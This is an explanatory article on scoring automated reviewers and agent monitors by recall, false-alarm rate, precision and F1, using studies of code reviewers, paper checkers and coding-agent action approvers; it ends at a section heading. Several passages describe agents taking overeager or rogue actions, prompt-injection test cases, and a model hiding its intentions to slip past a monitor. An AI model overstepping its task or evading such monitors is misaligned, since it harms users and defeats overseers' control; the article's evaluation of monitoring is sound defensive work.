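# Measuring automated reviewers by recall and false-alarm rate, and setting a recall floor

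## What an automated reviewer is and how its errors are counted

An automated reviewer is a system that examines items made by people or machines and flags those it judges to have a problem. An item can be a change to a program, a command that a software agent is about to run, a scientific paper, or a document in a large collection. Spam filters have done this for decades. Newer reviewers are mostly large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) given written instructions about what to look for. All automated reviewers make two kinds of error. They miss real problems, and they raise false alarms about items with nothing wrong. Misses usually affect whoever relies on the item later, while false alarms usually affect whoever has to read them, so the same reviewer can look good to one of these people and bad to the other.

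Code review is the most familiar case. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", a proposal that a colleague reads before the change joins the shared code. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs an automated reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and leave comments on the change. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to accept the change.

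A reviewer of agent actions has more power, because its verdict decides whether an action happens. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. A second model approves or denies its requests to act outside the sandbox, such as by contacting a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

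Automated reviewers of scientific papers write referee reports or lists of errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) deliberately put 357 problems, called seeded defects, into copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, then ran twelve systems on them. Their system, Skepthical, fetches the cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and recomputes numbers with code. It found 70.6% of the seeded defects in the astrophysics papers and 76.7% of those in the machine learning papers.

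A document screener is cruder and applies one yes-or-no question to every document in a large set. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three language models by giving them the full text of articles from eight journals and asking whether each article had "clear errors". All three models answered yes for most articles, and one, Gemma 3 27B, did so for almost all. A screener that flags almost everything would miss very little, but it would not separate the flawed articles from the sound ones.

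### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item is defective if it has a problem the reviewer should catch, and clean otherwise. If we already know which items are defective, each review has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Defective item | Catch (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| Clean item | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

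*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) uses a test collection made up of pairs of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The two contracts in a pair are nearly identical, but only one has a vulnerability. A reviewer that understands the code flags only the vulnerable contract. A reviewer that reacts to suggestive variable names will tend to flag both, which counts as one catch and one false alarm.

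Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 changes to a program, of which 100 are defective and 900 are clean. Each defective change has exactly one problem, so counting changes gives the same totals as counting problems. Reviewer A catches 90 of the defective changes and misses 10. It raises false alarms on 80 clean changes and correctly passes the other 820. Reviewer B catches 60 defective changes, misses 40, raises 20 false alarms, and correctly passes 880 clean changes.

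| Rate | Formula | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | catches ÷ (catches + misses) | 90/100 = .90 | 60/100 = .60 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes) | 80/900 = .089 | 20/900 = .022 |
| Precision | catches ÷ (catches + false alarms) | 90/170 = .53 | 60/80 = .75 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate, which describes the incoming work and not the reviewer, is the share of all items that are defective, here 100/1,000, or .10.

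Many benchmarks then merge precision and recall into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In counts, F1 is 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + misses + false alarms). Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the smaller of the two. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of .10, the ordinary average is .55 and F1 is .18.

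Recall and false-alarm rate were in use long before automated reviewers. Psychologists and radar engineers in the 1950s counted an observer's hits and false alarms, and signal detection theory grew out of that work. Medical researchers evaluate diagnostic tests by sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate).

Real reviewers are harder to score than A and B, partly because they can report many problems, called findings, in a single item. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of them, a recall of .71, and produced 512 findings in all. The study doesn't establish the system's precision, because nobody checked whether the other findings were right. The original papers surely had faults of their own, so a precision of 71/512, or about .14, would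 be unfair to the system. Litvak acknowledges this and claims only to have measured recall.

### Why one error usually trades against the other

A reviewer can be thought of as giving every item a suspicion score and flagging those that score above a threshold. Defective items tend to score higher than clean ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore adds flags from both groups, which raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, and raising the threshold reduces both. The pair of rates at one setting is the reviewer's operating point. A and B could be two operating points of one program or two unrelated programs; the counts aren't enough to tell which. At the extremes, a reviewer that passes everything has both rates at 0, and one that flags everything has both at 1. Gemma 3 27B came close to flagging everything in the article-screening study.

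A language model often gives a verdict without a score. The wording of its instructions then determines how readily it reports a fault, as a threshold would for a score. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes steering OpenAI's code reviewer this way, with guidelines that ranged from reporting only severe faults it was sure of to reporting everything it could find. Broader guidelines raised recall but lowered precision.

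Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports numbers for both errors, at two operating points, for a reviewer that approves or blocks actions proposed by the company's coding agent. The reviewer has two stages. The first gives a fast yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. The second uses step-by-step reasoning to re-examine whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted.

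| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 83% |

A second stage that sees only flagged actions can remove flags but cannot add any, so neither recall nor the false-alarm rate can go up. In the measurement, adding this stage cut the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth of its former level and made misses about two and a half times as frequent. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. Anthropic advises against using the reviewer to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

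The trade-off between recall and false alarms applies only while the reviewer stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex, with special scaffolding and access to the whole codebase, had both higher precision and higher recall than the earlier GPT-5. A more capable reviewer has less overlap between the two groups of scores. It still has a threshold to set, but at least one setting beats the old reviewer on both measures.

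### Different denominators

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean changes that are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Reviewer A flags 80 of 900 clean changes, so its false-alarm rate is 8.9%. Those 80 false alarms make up 47% of its 170 flags, so its precision is 53%.

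The base rate connects the two:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose reviewer A is used on a project where only 10 changes in 1,000 are defective. If its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it catches 9 of the defective changes and raises 88 false alarms. Its precision drops from .53 to .09, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

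This matters when reading companies' announcements. Anthropic writes that engineers mark less than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a share of findings, so it relates to precision, and it probably makes precision look higher than it is, since a finding that everyone ignored doesn't get marked. The false-alarm rate could still be almost anything. The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot make up about 1% of the 720 actions sent to the reviewer and 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because some or all of the denials may have been right.

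Trębacz and colleagues get closer by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with real requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, so its false-alarm rate is 0.9% if the users were always right. That assumption is doubtful. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and only 143 of them blocked it. Some of the reviewer's apparent false alarms may therefore be dangerous requests that users wrongly approved. Anthropic's own reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, a recall of 89%. The experiment can't give a false-alarm rate, because every command in it was dangerous.

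Good comments don't show that a reviewer has good recall either. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Language-model judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The 78.0% is not quite a precision, because "useful" comments include sound suggestions about things other than defects.

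Two studies of paper checkers report similar percentages, but these measure different things and can't be used to tell which checker is better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a recall of 89.7% on 29 known errors in 26 papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a precision of 83.2% for a checker built on GPT-5, which is the share of 316 flagged mistakes that human experts confirmed.

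### Which class is called positive

In the tables above, "positive" means "has a problem", as it does in medical tests. Some researchers use the opposite convention. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked language models whether a program met a written requirement. "Yes" counted as positive, so correct code was the positive class. Their "false positive" is a buggy program that the model accepted, and their "false negative" is a correct program that it rejected.

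One row of their results, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the HumanEval set of short programming problems with the plainest prompt, translates as follows.

| Label in Jin and Chen | Value | What the model did | Name in the terms used above |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.44% | Accepted buggy programs | Miss rate (recall 97.6%) |
| False-negative rate | 26.2% | Rejected correct programs | False-alarm rate |

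This model catches nearly every bug but rejects more than a quarter of the correct programs, an example of what Jin and Chen call over-correction. A reader who skims the column heads will conclude the opposite, that the model rarely rejects correct code but misses a quarter of the bugs. Jin and Chen define their labels clearly, but the definitions are lost when someone copies a figure into a slide or comparison table.

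Changing which class counts as positive only swaps the names of the two error rates, and anyone who finds the definition can swap them back. But it changes the value of F1. The test set has one buggy and one correct version of each program, so the row above is enough to calculate the model's F1 both ways. For the same verdicts, it is .87 with defective code as the positive class and .84 with correct code as the positive class.

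## Why a single F1 score hides what matters

In the worked example above, 100 of 1,000 changes are defective. Reviewer A catches 90 of them and raises 80 false alarms, while reviewer B catches 60 and raises 20. A hospital software team would probably want A, while a volunteer who maintains a small website in the evenings might well prefer B. F1 doesn't help either of them choose, because it is the same for both reviewers.

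This is easiest to see with F1 written in terms of three counts. Let TP be the number of catches, FP the number of false alarms and P the number of real defects. Misses are then P − TP, and the earlier formula becomes

F1 = 2TP ÷ (TP + FP + P)

For A, F1 is 180 ÷ (90 + 80 + 100), or .667. For B it is 120 ÷ (60 + 20 + 100), also .667. A team that replaced B with A would get 30 more catches and 60 more false alarms, but its F1 score would not change.

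### The price that F1 puts on a miss

Going from B to A costs two false alarms per extra catch. F1 stays level because two is exactly the going rate at a score of .667. To find the rate at any other score F, suppose a new version of a reviewer makes one more catch and x more false alarms. The numerator of F1 grows by 2 and the denominator by 1 + x, so the score stays where it was if 2 ÷ (1 + x) equals F. That gives

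x = (2 − F) ÷ F

| F1 now | False alarms that one extra catch is worth |
|---|---|
| .20 | 9 |
| .50 | 3 |
| .667 | 2 |
| .80 | 1.5 |
| 1.00 | 1 |

A new version scores higher than the old one if it adds fewer false alarms per extra catch than this limit, and lower if it adds more. The limit never drops below 1, so F1 never treats a miss as less serious than a false alarm. It is otherwise hard to defend, because it falls as the reviewer's score rises. Suppose a team's first reviewer has an F1 of .20, which puts the limit at 9. A change that adds one catch and eight false alarms raises the score, so the team keeps it. A year later the reviewer's F1 is .80 and the limit is 1.5. A change that adds one catch and two false alarms now lowers the score, so the team rejects it, even though a missed bug does as much damage as it did a year ago and a false alarm wastes as many minutes. Nobody on the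 team chose these limits, and most of them probably don't know that the limits exist.

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, proved a general version of this for any collection of classifiers (programs that sort items into classes, as a reviewer does). If F is the best F1 that any of them reaches, the classifier that reaches it also has the lowest total cost when each miss costs 1 − F/2 and each false alarm costs F/2. The ratio of those costs is again (2 − F) ÷ F. The costs depend on F, which isn't known until the best classifier is found, so Puthiya Parambath and colleagues try a range of costs, train a classifier for each, and keep the one with the highest F1. A team that knows its actual costs for a miss and a false alarm could skip this search and minimise those costs directly.

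The exchange rate between catches and false alarms also determines a reviewer's threshold. Suppose the reviewer gives each item a calibrated probability of being defective, meaning that about 30% of the items given a probability of .3 really are defective. Flagging an item with probability s adds, on average, s catches and 1 − s false alarms. At an F1 score of F, one more catch makes up for (2 − F) ÷ F false alarms, so the flag is worthwhile if s × (2 − F) ÷ F is at least 1 − s, which simplifies to s ≥ F/2. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half of the best attainable F1, which is the main result of *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014).

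If the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm were fixed, the threshold for flagging an item would be fixed too. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of .1. If it is the most suspicious item in its batch, the F1-maximising rule flags it. If it sits in a large batch where every other item has a probability of .5, the best F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the rule doesn't flag it. This would be a strange policy for a reviewer of agent actions, since whether it blocked a risky command would depend on how risky the other commands were that day.

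### Changing the base rate changes the winner

A and B tie only because 10% of the changes were defective. If that share were different and both reviewers kept the same recall and false-alarm rates, their F1 scores would no longer be equal.

| Share of changes that are defective | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | .09 | .21 | .17 | .32 |
| 10% | .53 | .75 | .667 | .667 |
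| 50% | .91 | .96 | .91 | .74 |

At 1%, B looks nearly twice as good as A. At 50%, A is clearly ahead.

The base rate changes how many false alarms come with each extra catch. At 1%, switching from B to A gains 3 catches per thousand changes and adds 66 false alarms, or 22 per extra catch, which is far too many for F1 to improve at those scores. At 50%, it gains 150 catches and adds 33 false alarms, about one for every five extra catches, and a ratio that low always raises F1. A benchmark designer who makes half of the test items defective, because those are the interesting ones, therefore tilts the ranking toward reviewers that flag a lot.

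The formula for precision given earlier has an equivalent in odds that is easier to do in one's head:

odds that a flag is right = odds that an item is defective × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

The last factor depends on the reviewer, and the one before it depends on the incoming work. The last factor is about 10 for A and 27 for B, so at every base rate B's flags are more trustworthy than A's. A misses a smaller share of the defects than B, also regardless of base rate. Both facts would still hold on another project if its defects were about as hard to spot, but you can't recover either from an F1 score.

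A monitor for coding agents shows how large the effect can get. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested several monitors that watch an agent step by step and raise an alert if it does something outside its task that causes or risks harm, such as sending passwords to an outside server. The best monitor, LLMJudge, uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini. On 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, it had a recall of .954, a false-alarm rate of .056 and an F1 of .95.

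Half of those runs were rogue, a share no company would tolerate in practice. Felicia and colleagues therefore calculated precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger collection of 7,935. Recall is about 17 times the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds that a run is rogue, 81 to 919, by 17 gives 1.5, or three right alerts for every two wrong ones, which is a precision of .60. F1 at this base rate would be .74.

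But the 8.1% reflects how many rogue runs the researchers chose to generate. They call it conservative compared with published failure rates of 24% and up, but some of those rates come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents doing ordinary work may go wrong far less often. If one run in a thousand is rogue, the same monitor has a precision of about .02, with roughly 59 false alarms for every catch, and an F1 of .03. Recall is still .954 and the false-alarm rate is still .056. The false-alarm rate is the weak point because it comes from about six false alarms on 108 clean runs, and at low base rates precision and F1 depend heavily on it.

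### Scoring well by flagging everything

People often recommend F1 because it gives a low score to a reviewer that flags every item, but whether it does depends on the base rate. A reviewer that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b ÷ (1 + b). That is .02 if 1% of the items are defective and .18 if 10% are. If half are defective, it is .667, the same score as A and B got in the original example.

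StaticGuard, another monitor in StepShield, compares the agent's steps with 847 text patterns associated with security problems. It flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs and 77.8% of the clean ones, so an alert is very weak evidence that a run is rogue. Its F1 was .65, slightly below what a monitor would score by flagging all 216 runs. ConstraintGuard, which enforces 23 categories of rules, flagged 24.1% of the rogue runs and 25.0% of the clean ones, and its F1 was .32. Both monitors are close to useless, and their F1 scores differ almost entirely because StaticGuard flags more runs.

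StaticGuard's recall also overstates its performance. An alert at any point in a rogue run counted as a catch, but StaticGuard's alerts came on average five steps before the violation, set off by harmless code. Only 23% of its catches came within the three steps after the agent went wrong, about what random timing would produce, compared with 89% for LLMJudge. So recall and false-alarm rate, even when reported separately, can leave out the timing of alerts, which matters to whoever has to stop the agent.

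Lipton and colleagues proved that a reviewer with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, whatever the base rate. They also found a similar problem in their own system, which assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. Each term had its own threshold, chosen to maximise the average F1 across terms. When the system had no useful information about a rare term, this procedure sometimes set the threshold close to zero, and the system assigned a few such terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The average F1 over thousands of terms was still good enough that nobody would have noticed the problem from the score.

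On a small test set, tuning by F1 can also lead to the opposite extreme, flagging almost nothing. Suppose 1% of items are defective and the reviewer's scores are random. The item with the top score has a 1 in 100 chance of being defective, and if it is, flagging it alone gives a higher F1 than flagging everything. By the formula in the same paper, this can happen until the test set has about 9,900 items, so tuning on a few hundred could produce either extreme.

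High base rates are common in tests of reviewers and can make their scores look excellent. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) built a large benchmark for coding agents from real pull requests and used language models to review the quality of its tasks. They compared three of these automated reviewers with two experienced human reviewers. The precision, recall and false-alarm rates below come from their paper, and F1 is calculated from the precision and recall.

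| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .926 | .921 | .615 | .92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .946 | .884 | .423 | .91 |
| GPT-5 | .952 | .370 | .154 | .53 |
| Senior human | .964 | .991 | .308 | .98 |
| Lead human | .963 | .963 | .308 | .96 |
| Flags everything | .893 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .94 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has precision and recall of about .92, yet it flagged 61.5% of the items it should have passed. There were too few of those items to lower its precision much. The rates in all five rows fit a sample of 216 positive tasks and 26 negative ones. With that mix, a reviewer that flags everything gets a higher F1 than all three language models, as the last row shows.

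It is not certain which class is positive here. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-5's caution comes "at the cost of missing many problematic instances", which implies that problematic tasks are the positive class. Nearly nine in ten of the sampled tasks would then be problematic, which is surprising for a benchmark that its builders consider usable. If the labels are the other way round, .615 is a miss rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 let through 16 of the 26 bad tasks. Either way, it got most of the smaller class wrong, and the reported F1 barely reflects this. If the smaller class were the positive one, the F1 for the same verdicts would be .38.

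### One change to a reviewer, two opposite scores

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the two errors separately in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, so their results show what a single score would have hidden. They collected 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark made of real bug reports, and so counted as a success. A stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct. A reviewer is needed to catch wrong patches like these, which ordinary testing missed.

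Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read and run the code but had no internet access, and they were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

The paper's main measures were "false success" (the miss rate), the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepted, and "false alarm" (the false-alarm rate), the share of correct patches that it rejected. The paper also gives "balanced agreement" (elsewhere called balanced accuracy), the average of recall and the share of correct patches accepted. It does not give F1, so the F1 column below is calculated from the counts, with a wrong patch as the positive class.

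| Model and effort | Misses (of 55) | False alarms (of 35) | Balanced agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 2 | .635 | .48 |
| Opus, medium | 26 | 2 | .735 | .67 |
| Opus, high | 25 | 2 | .744 | .69 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 | 2 | .644 | .50 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 | 3 | .657 | .55 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 | 3 | .712 | .65 |
| Haiku, low | 43 | 2 | .581 | .35 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 | 7 | .582 | .49 |
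| Haiku, high | 28 | 4 | .688 | .63 |

Every model missed fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only 1 that it had caught at low effort. For Opus, medium effort did nearly as well as high and cost 20% less, but the researchers had decided in advance that only a saving of at least 30% would be material. For Sonnet and Haiku, medium effort was much cheaper than high (by 39% and 51%), but it missed more wrong patches, and the data couldn't establish that it stayed within 15 percentage points of high effort. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, so none of these reviewers would reliably stop them on its own.

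When Haiku went from low to medium effort, its misses fell from 43 to 35 and its false alarms rose from 2 to 7. Balanced agreement stayed at .58, so anyone tracking only that number would conclude that the extra effort hadn't helped. But F1 rose from .35 to .49, which looks like a clear improvement.

The two scores differ because they weight catches and false alarms differently. In balanced agreement, one more catch adds 1/55 to recall and one more false alarm takes 1/35 from the other rate, so a catch offsets 35/55, or .64, of a false alarm. Haiku's 8 extra catches offset 5.1 false alarms, and it raised 5 more, so its balanced agreement hardly moved. At an F1 of .35, a catch offsets 4.7 false alarms, and the same 8 catches would have offset nearly 38. Neither weighting reflects the harm a wrong patch does when it reaches users. The two scores can also rank reviewers in opposite orders. Haiku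 at medium effort is slightly ahead of Opus at low effort on F1, but well behind it on balanced agreement.

The sample also had a far higher share of wrong patches than a reviewer would usually see. According to Shen and colleagues, the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. At that base rate, moving Haiku from low to medium effort would add about five false alarms for each extra wrong patch caught, and F1 would rise only from .29 to .31. The benefit to someone who merges whatever the reviewer accepts would also be small. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of the patches are correct, compared with 85.7% of those Haiku accepts at low effort and 86.2% at medium.

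The researchers caught the problem with two limits on false alarms, which they had set before the Opus reviews began. They would accept medium effort as good enough only if medium and high effort each rejected at most 6 of the correct patches, and if medium rejected at most 4 that high accepted. Opus and Sonnet stayed within both limits. Haiku exceeded both, rejecting 7 correct patches at medium effort, 5 of which it accepted at high effort. The trade was also avoidable, because high effort reduced both Haiku's misses and its false alarms, at a cost of less than a cent per review.

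This is a small preprint, and two of its three authors belong to Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts a reviewer in front of code changes. They publicly registered their plan for Opus only and applied the limits to Sonnet and Haiku after seeing the data, which weakens the result for Haiku in particular. Three of Haiku's verdicts at medium effort were malformed and counted as rejections, so a few of its catches or false alarms may not be real judgments. Many of the labels are also open to dispute, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Whatever the true numbers are, the arithmetic still holds, and 8 more catches with 5 more false alarms would leave one score flat while sharply raising the other.

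### The case for F1

F1 is popular for good reasons. When it caught on, the usual alternative was accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which is a very poor measure when defects are rare. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues give the standard example, in which 5 items in 100 are positive and a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Its F1 is 0. At low base rates, F1 is also low for a program that flags everything, as the figures above show. And if several tools review the same items, they all face the same base rate, so a change in the mix can't change their ranking.

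F1 also has a practical advantage in that it doesn't require a count of clean items, which is often impossible to get. For example, a code reviewer can write free-text comments anywhere in a change, so nobody can list all the comments it rightly didn't write. Without a count of correct passes, we can't calculate balanced accuracy or a false-alarm rate in the strict sense.

Many vendors and researchers therefore report precision, recall and F1, and rank reviewers by F1. A typical example is a leaderboard from Augment Code, which sells a code reviewer. In *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, Utture (2025) ran seven tools on 50 pull requests and compared their comments with a list of known issues. He ranks the tools by F-score, which he calls "the single best measure of overall review quality", and his company's own tool comes first.

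| Tool | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment Code Review | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| Cursor Bugbot | 60% | 41% | 49% |
| Greptile | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Codex Code Review | 68% | 29% | 41% |
| CodeRabbit | 36% | 43% | 39% |
| Claude Code | 23% | 51% | 31% |
| GitHub Copilot | 20% | 34% | 25% |

The choice of F1 makes little difference to first place, since Augment has the highest recall and only Codex has higher precision. (Augment also revised the list of known issues, partly by checking it against the tools' output, which is a separate reason for caution.) The choice matters a lot further down the table, where Codex and CodeRabbit are adjacent and two points apart. For every 100 known issues, Codex would find 29 and make about 14 wrong comments, while CodeRabbit would find 43 and make about 76. A team could reasonably accept one and reject the other. Claude Code has the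 second-highest recall of the seven tools but ranks sixth by F1.

A common dataset removes the base-rate problem, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give missed defects and false alarms. A lack of clean items is no reason to prefer F1 to precision and recall, which don't need clean items either. Utture reports both, so readers lose no information by ignoring the F1 column. If clean items are hard to define, the number of false comments per pull request is a workable substitute for the false-alarm rate, and it is closer to what programmers complain about.

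Some uses do require a single number, such as a contest with a prize or a program that tries thousands of settings overnight. Lipton and colleagues accept this, though they consider separate precision and recall more informative. That number doesn't have to be F1. The organiser can decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss and add up the weighted errors, or set a limit on one type of error and rank by the other.

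Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, is harsher, describing the measure as "based on a mistake" and unsuitable for most contexts. One fault is that F1 can score two reviewers in the same table on different scales, because the weight it gives precision depends on how many flags each reviewer raises. F1 is equal to a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, in which the weight on precision is the number of flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of defects. With 100 defects, precision gets 63% of the weight for reviewer A, which raised 170 flags, but 44% for reviewer B, which raised 80.

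### Other single numbers

F1 belongs to a family called F-beta, in which a parameter β shifts the emphasis:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP ÷ ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × misses + FP)

With β = 1 this is F1. Larger values put more weight on misses, and smaller values put more weight on false alarms. With β = 2, reviewer A scores .79 and B scores .63. With β = .5, A scores .58 and B scores .71. Whoever chooses β must at least say which error is worse, and Shen and colleagues recommend that future studies name the weight and the expected share of wrong patches in advance. But the number of false alarms that one catch is worth depends on the score F as well as on β. It is (1 + β² − F) ÷ F, based on the error weights that Puthiya Parambath and colleagues derive. With β = 2 that is 4 for a perfect reviewer, 9 at a score of .50 and 24 at a score of .20. Someone who picks β = 2 because recall seems "twice as important"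 unknowingly accepts all of these ratios.

Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. It depends only on recall and the false-alarm rate, so it stays at .91 for A and .79 for B whatever the base rate. That makes it steadier than F1 across datasets, but the number of false alarms needed to offset one catch in the score changes with the base rate. That number equals the number of clean items per defective item, which is 9 if 10% of the items are defective and 999 if 0.1% are. Few people would read 999 false alarms to catch one more bug in a website, though some might to stop an agent from deleting a hospital's database.

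Another approach is to fix recall and compare reviewers on precision alone. This is common in technology-assisted review, where software helps lawyers and medical researchers find relevant documents in a large collection. Medical reviews typically fix recall at 95% and legal searches at around 80%. The recall target sets how many misses are acceptable, but precision still depends on the base rate.

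*Normalised Precision at Fixed Recall for Evaluating TAR* (Kusa, Peikos and colleagues, 2024) showed that precision at a fixed recall depends on how many of the documents are relevant. If 200 of 2,000 documents are relevant, a system at 95% recall finds 190 of them. At worst it also returns all 1,800 irrelevant documents, for a precision of about .10. If 1,000 of the 2,000 are relevant, the worst possible precision is .49. A system that returns every irrelevant document in the second collection can therefore score higher than a decent system on the first. Across 100 medical reviews, precision at 95% recall correlated at .74 with the percentage of relevant documents.

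To fix this, they rescale precision so that the worst possible result is always 0. The rescaled score equals precision multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate, and its correlation with the percentage of relevant documents was only .13. But it is still a merged score, and the base rate still affects it. With reviewer A's rates, it would be .48 when 10% of the items are defective and .08 when 1% are.

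The formula for the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall has no such dependence, so it is the better number to carry from one dataset to another. Even so, the rate was higher in collections with more relevant documents (correlation .57). The formula doesn't explain this, so those collections were probably harder to sort for some other reason. A reviewer's false-alarm rate on one company's code is therefore at best a rough guide to its rate on another's.

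## Building a test set that measures both errors

Recall depends only on defective items, and the false-alarm rate depends only on clean ones, so a tester can collect the two groups from different places. This is usually necessary because defects are rare. If 1% of a team's changes are defective, collecting 100 defective changes would require drawing about 10,000 at random and paying someone to find every defect in them. Known defects therefore have to come from a source where they are more common. Clean items are plentiful in ordinary traffic, and made-up ones are a poor substitute, because many false alarms come from odd but harmless things that people really do, such as writing a script that deletes its own temporary files. Once the team has measured both rates, it can use the formula given earlier to calculate precision at whatever base rate it expects.

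### How OpenAI tested Auto-review

OpenAI's test of Auto-review, the reviewer that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, is a good model. The company's internal traffic contains too few of the rarer dangerous actions to measure recall, so Trębacz and colleagues measured false alarms on real requests and recall mostly on synthetic cases. (Anthropic also kept ordinary traffic and dangerous actions in separate sets when it tested auto mode.)

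| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval of real requests that users had approved, March 2026 | 99.1% |
| Recall on synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Recall on synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| Recall on whole runs from MonitoringBench (Hard) | 96.1% |

An overeager action goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting or doing something irreversible. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The 99.3% recall figure covers three kinds of attack: running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall dropped to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The researchers may be right, but they already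 knew the reviewer had missed these cases when they assessed them.

The MonitoringBench result uses a different unit, the run. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so the reviewer has many chances to catch it. A reviewer that catches each dangerous action half the time, independently of the others, would catch 97% of runs with five dangerous actions. A run would also count as caught if the reviewer rejected only a harmless action in it.

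This design can't measure how many of the dangerous actions that occur in real use would get past the reviewer. The synthetic cases cover only dangers that somebody thought of, and the post doesn't give the number of cases behind any of the rates. The design also can't measure what share of denials in daily use are right, since that depends on an unknown base rate. It leaves out everything that happens inside the sandbox, which Auto-review never checks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there or write a request that looks harmless.

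If the dangerous cases in a test set are synthetic and the harmless ones are real, a reviewer that flags anything that looks staged can score well on both recall and false-alarm rate. The remedy is to write a harmless twin for each synthetic case, with the same style and setting but nothing dangerous in it, and to measure false alarms on the twins as well as on the real cases.

### Where known defects come from

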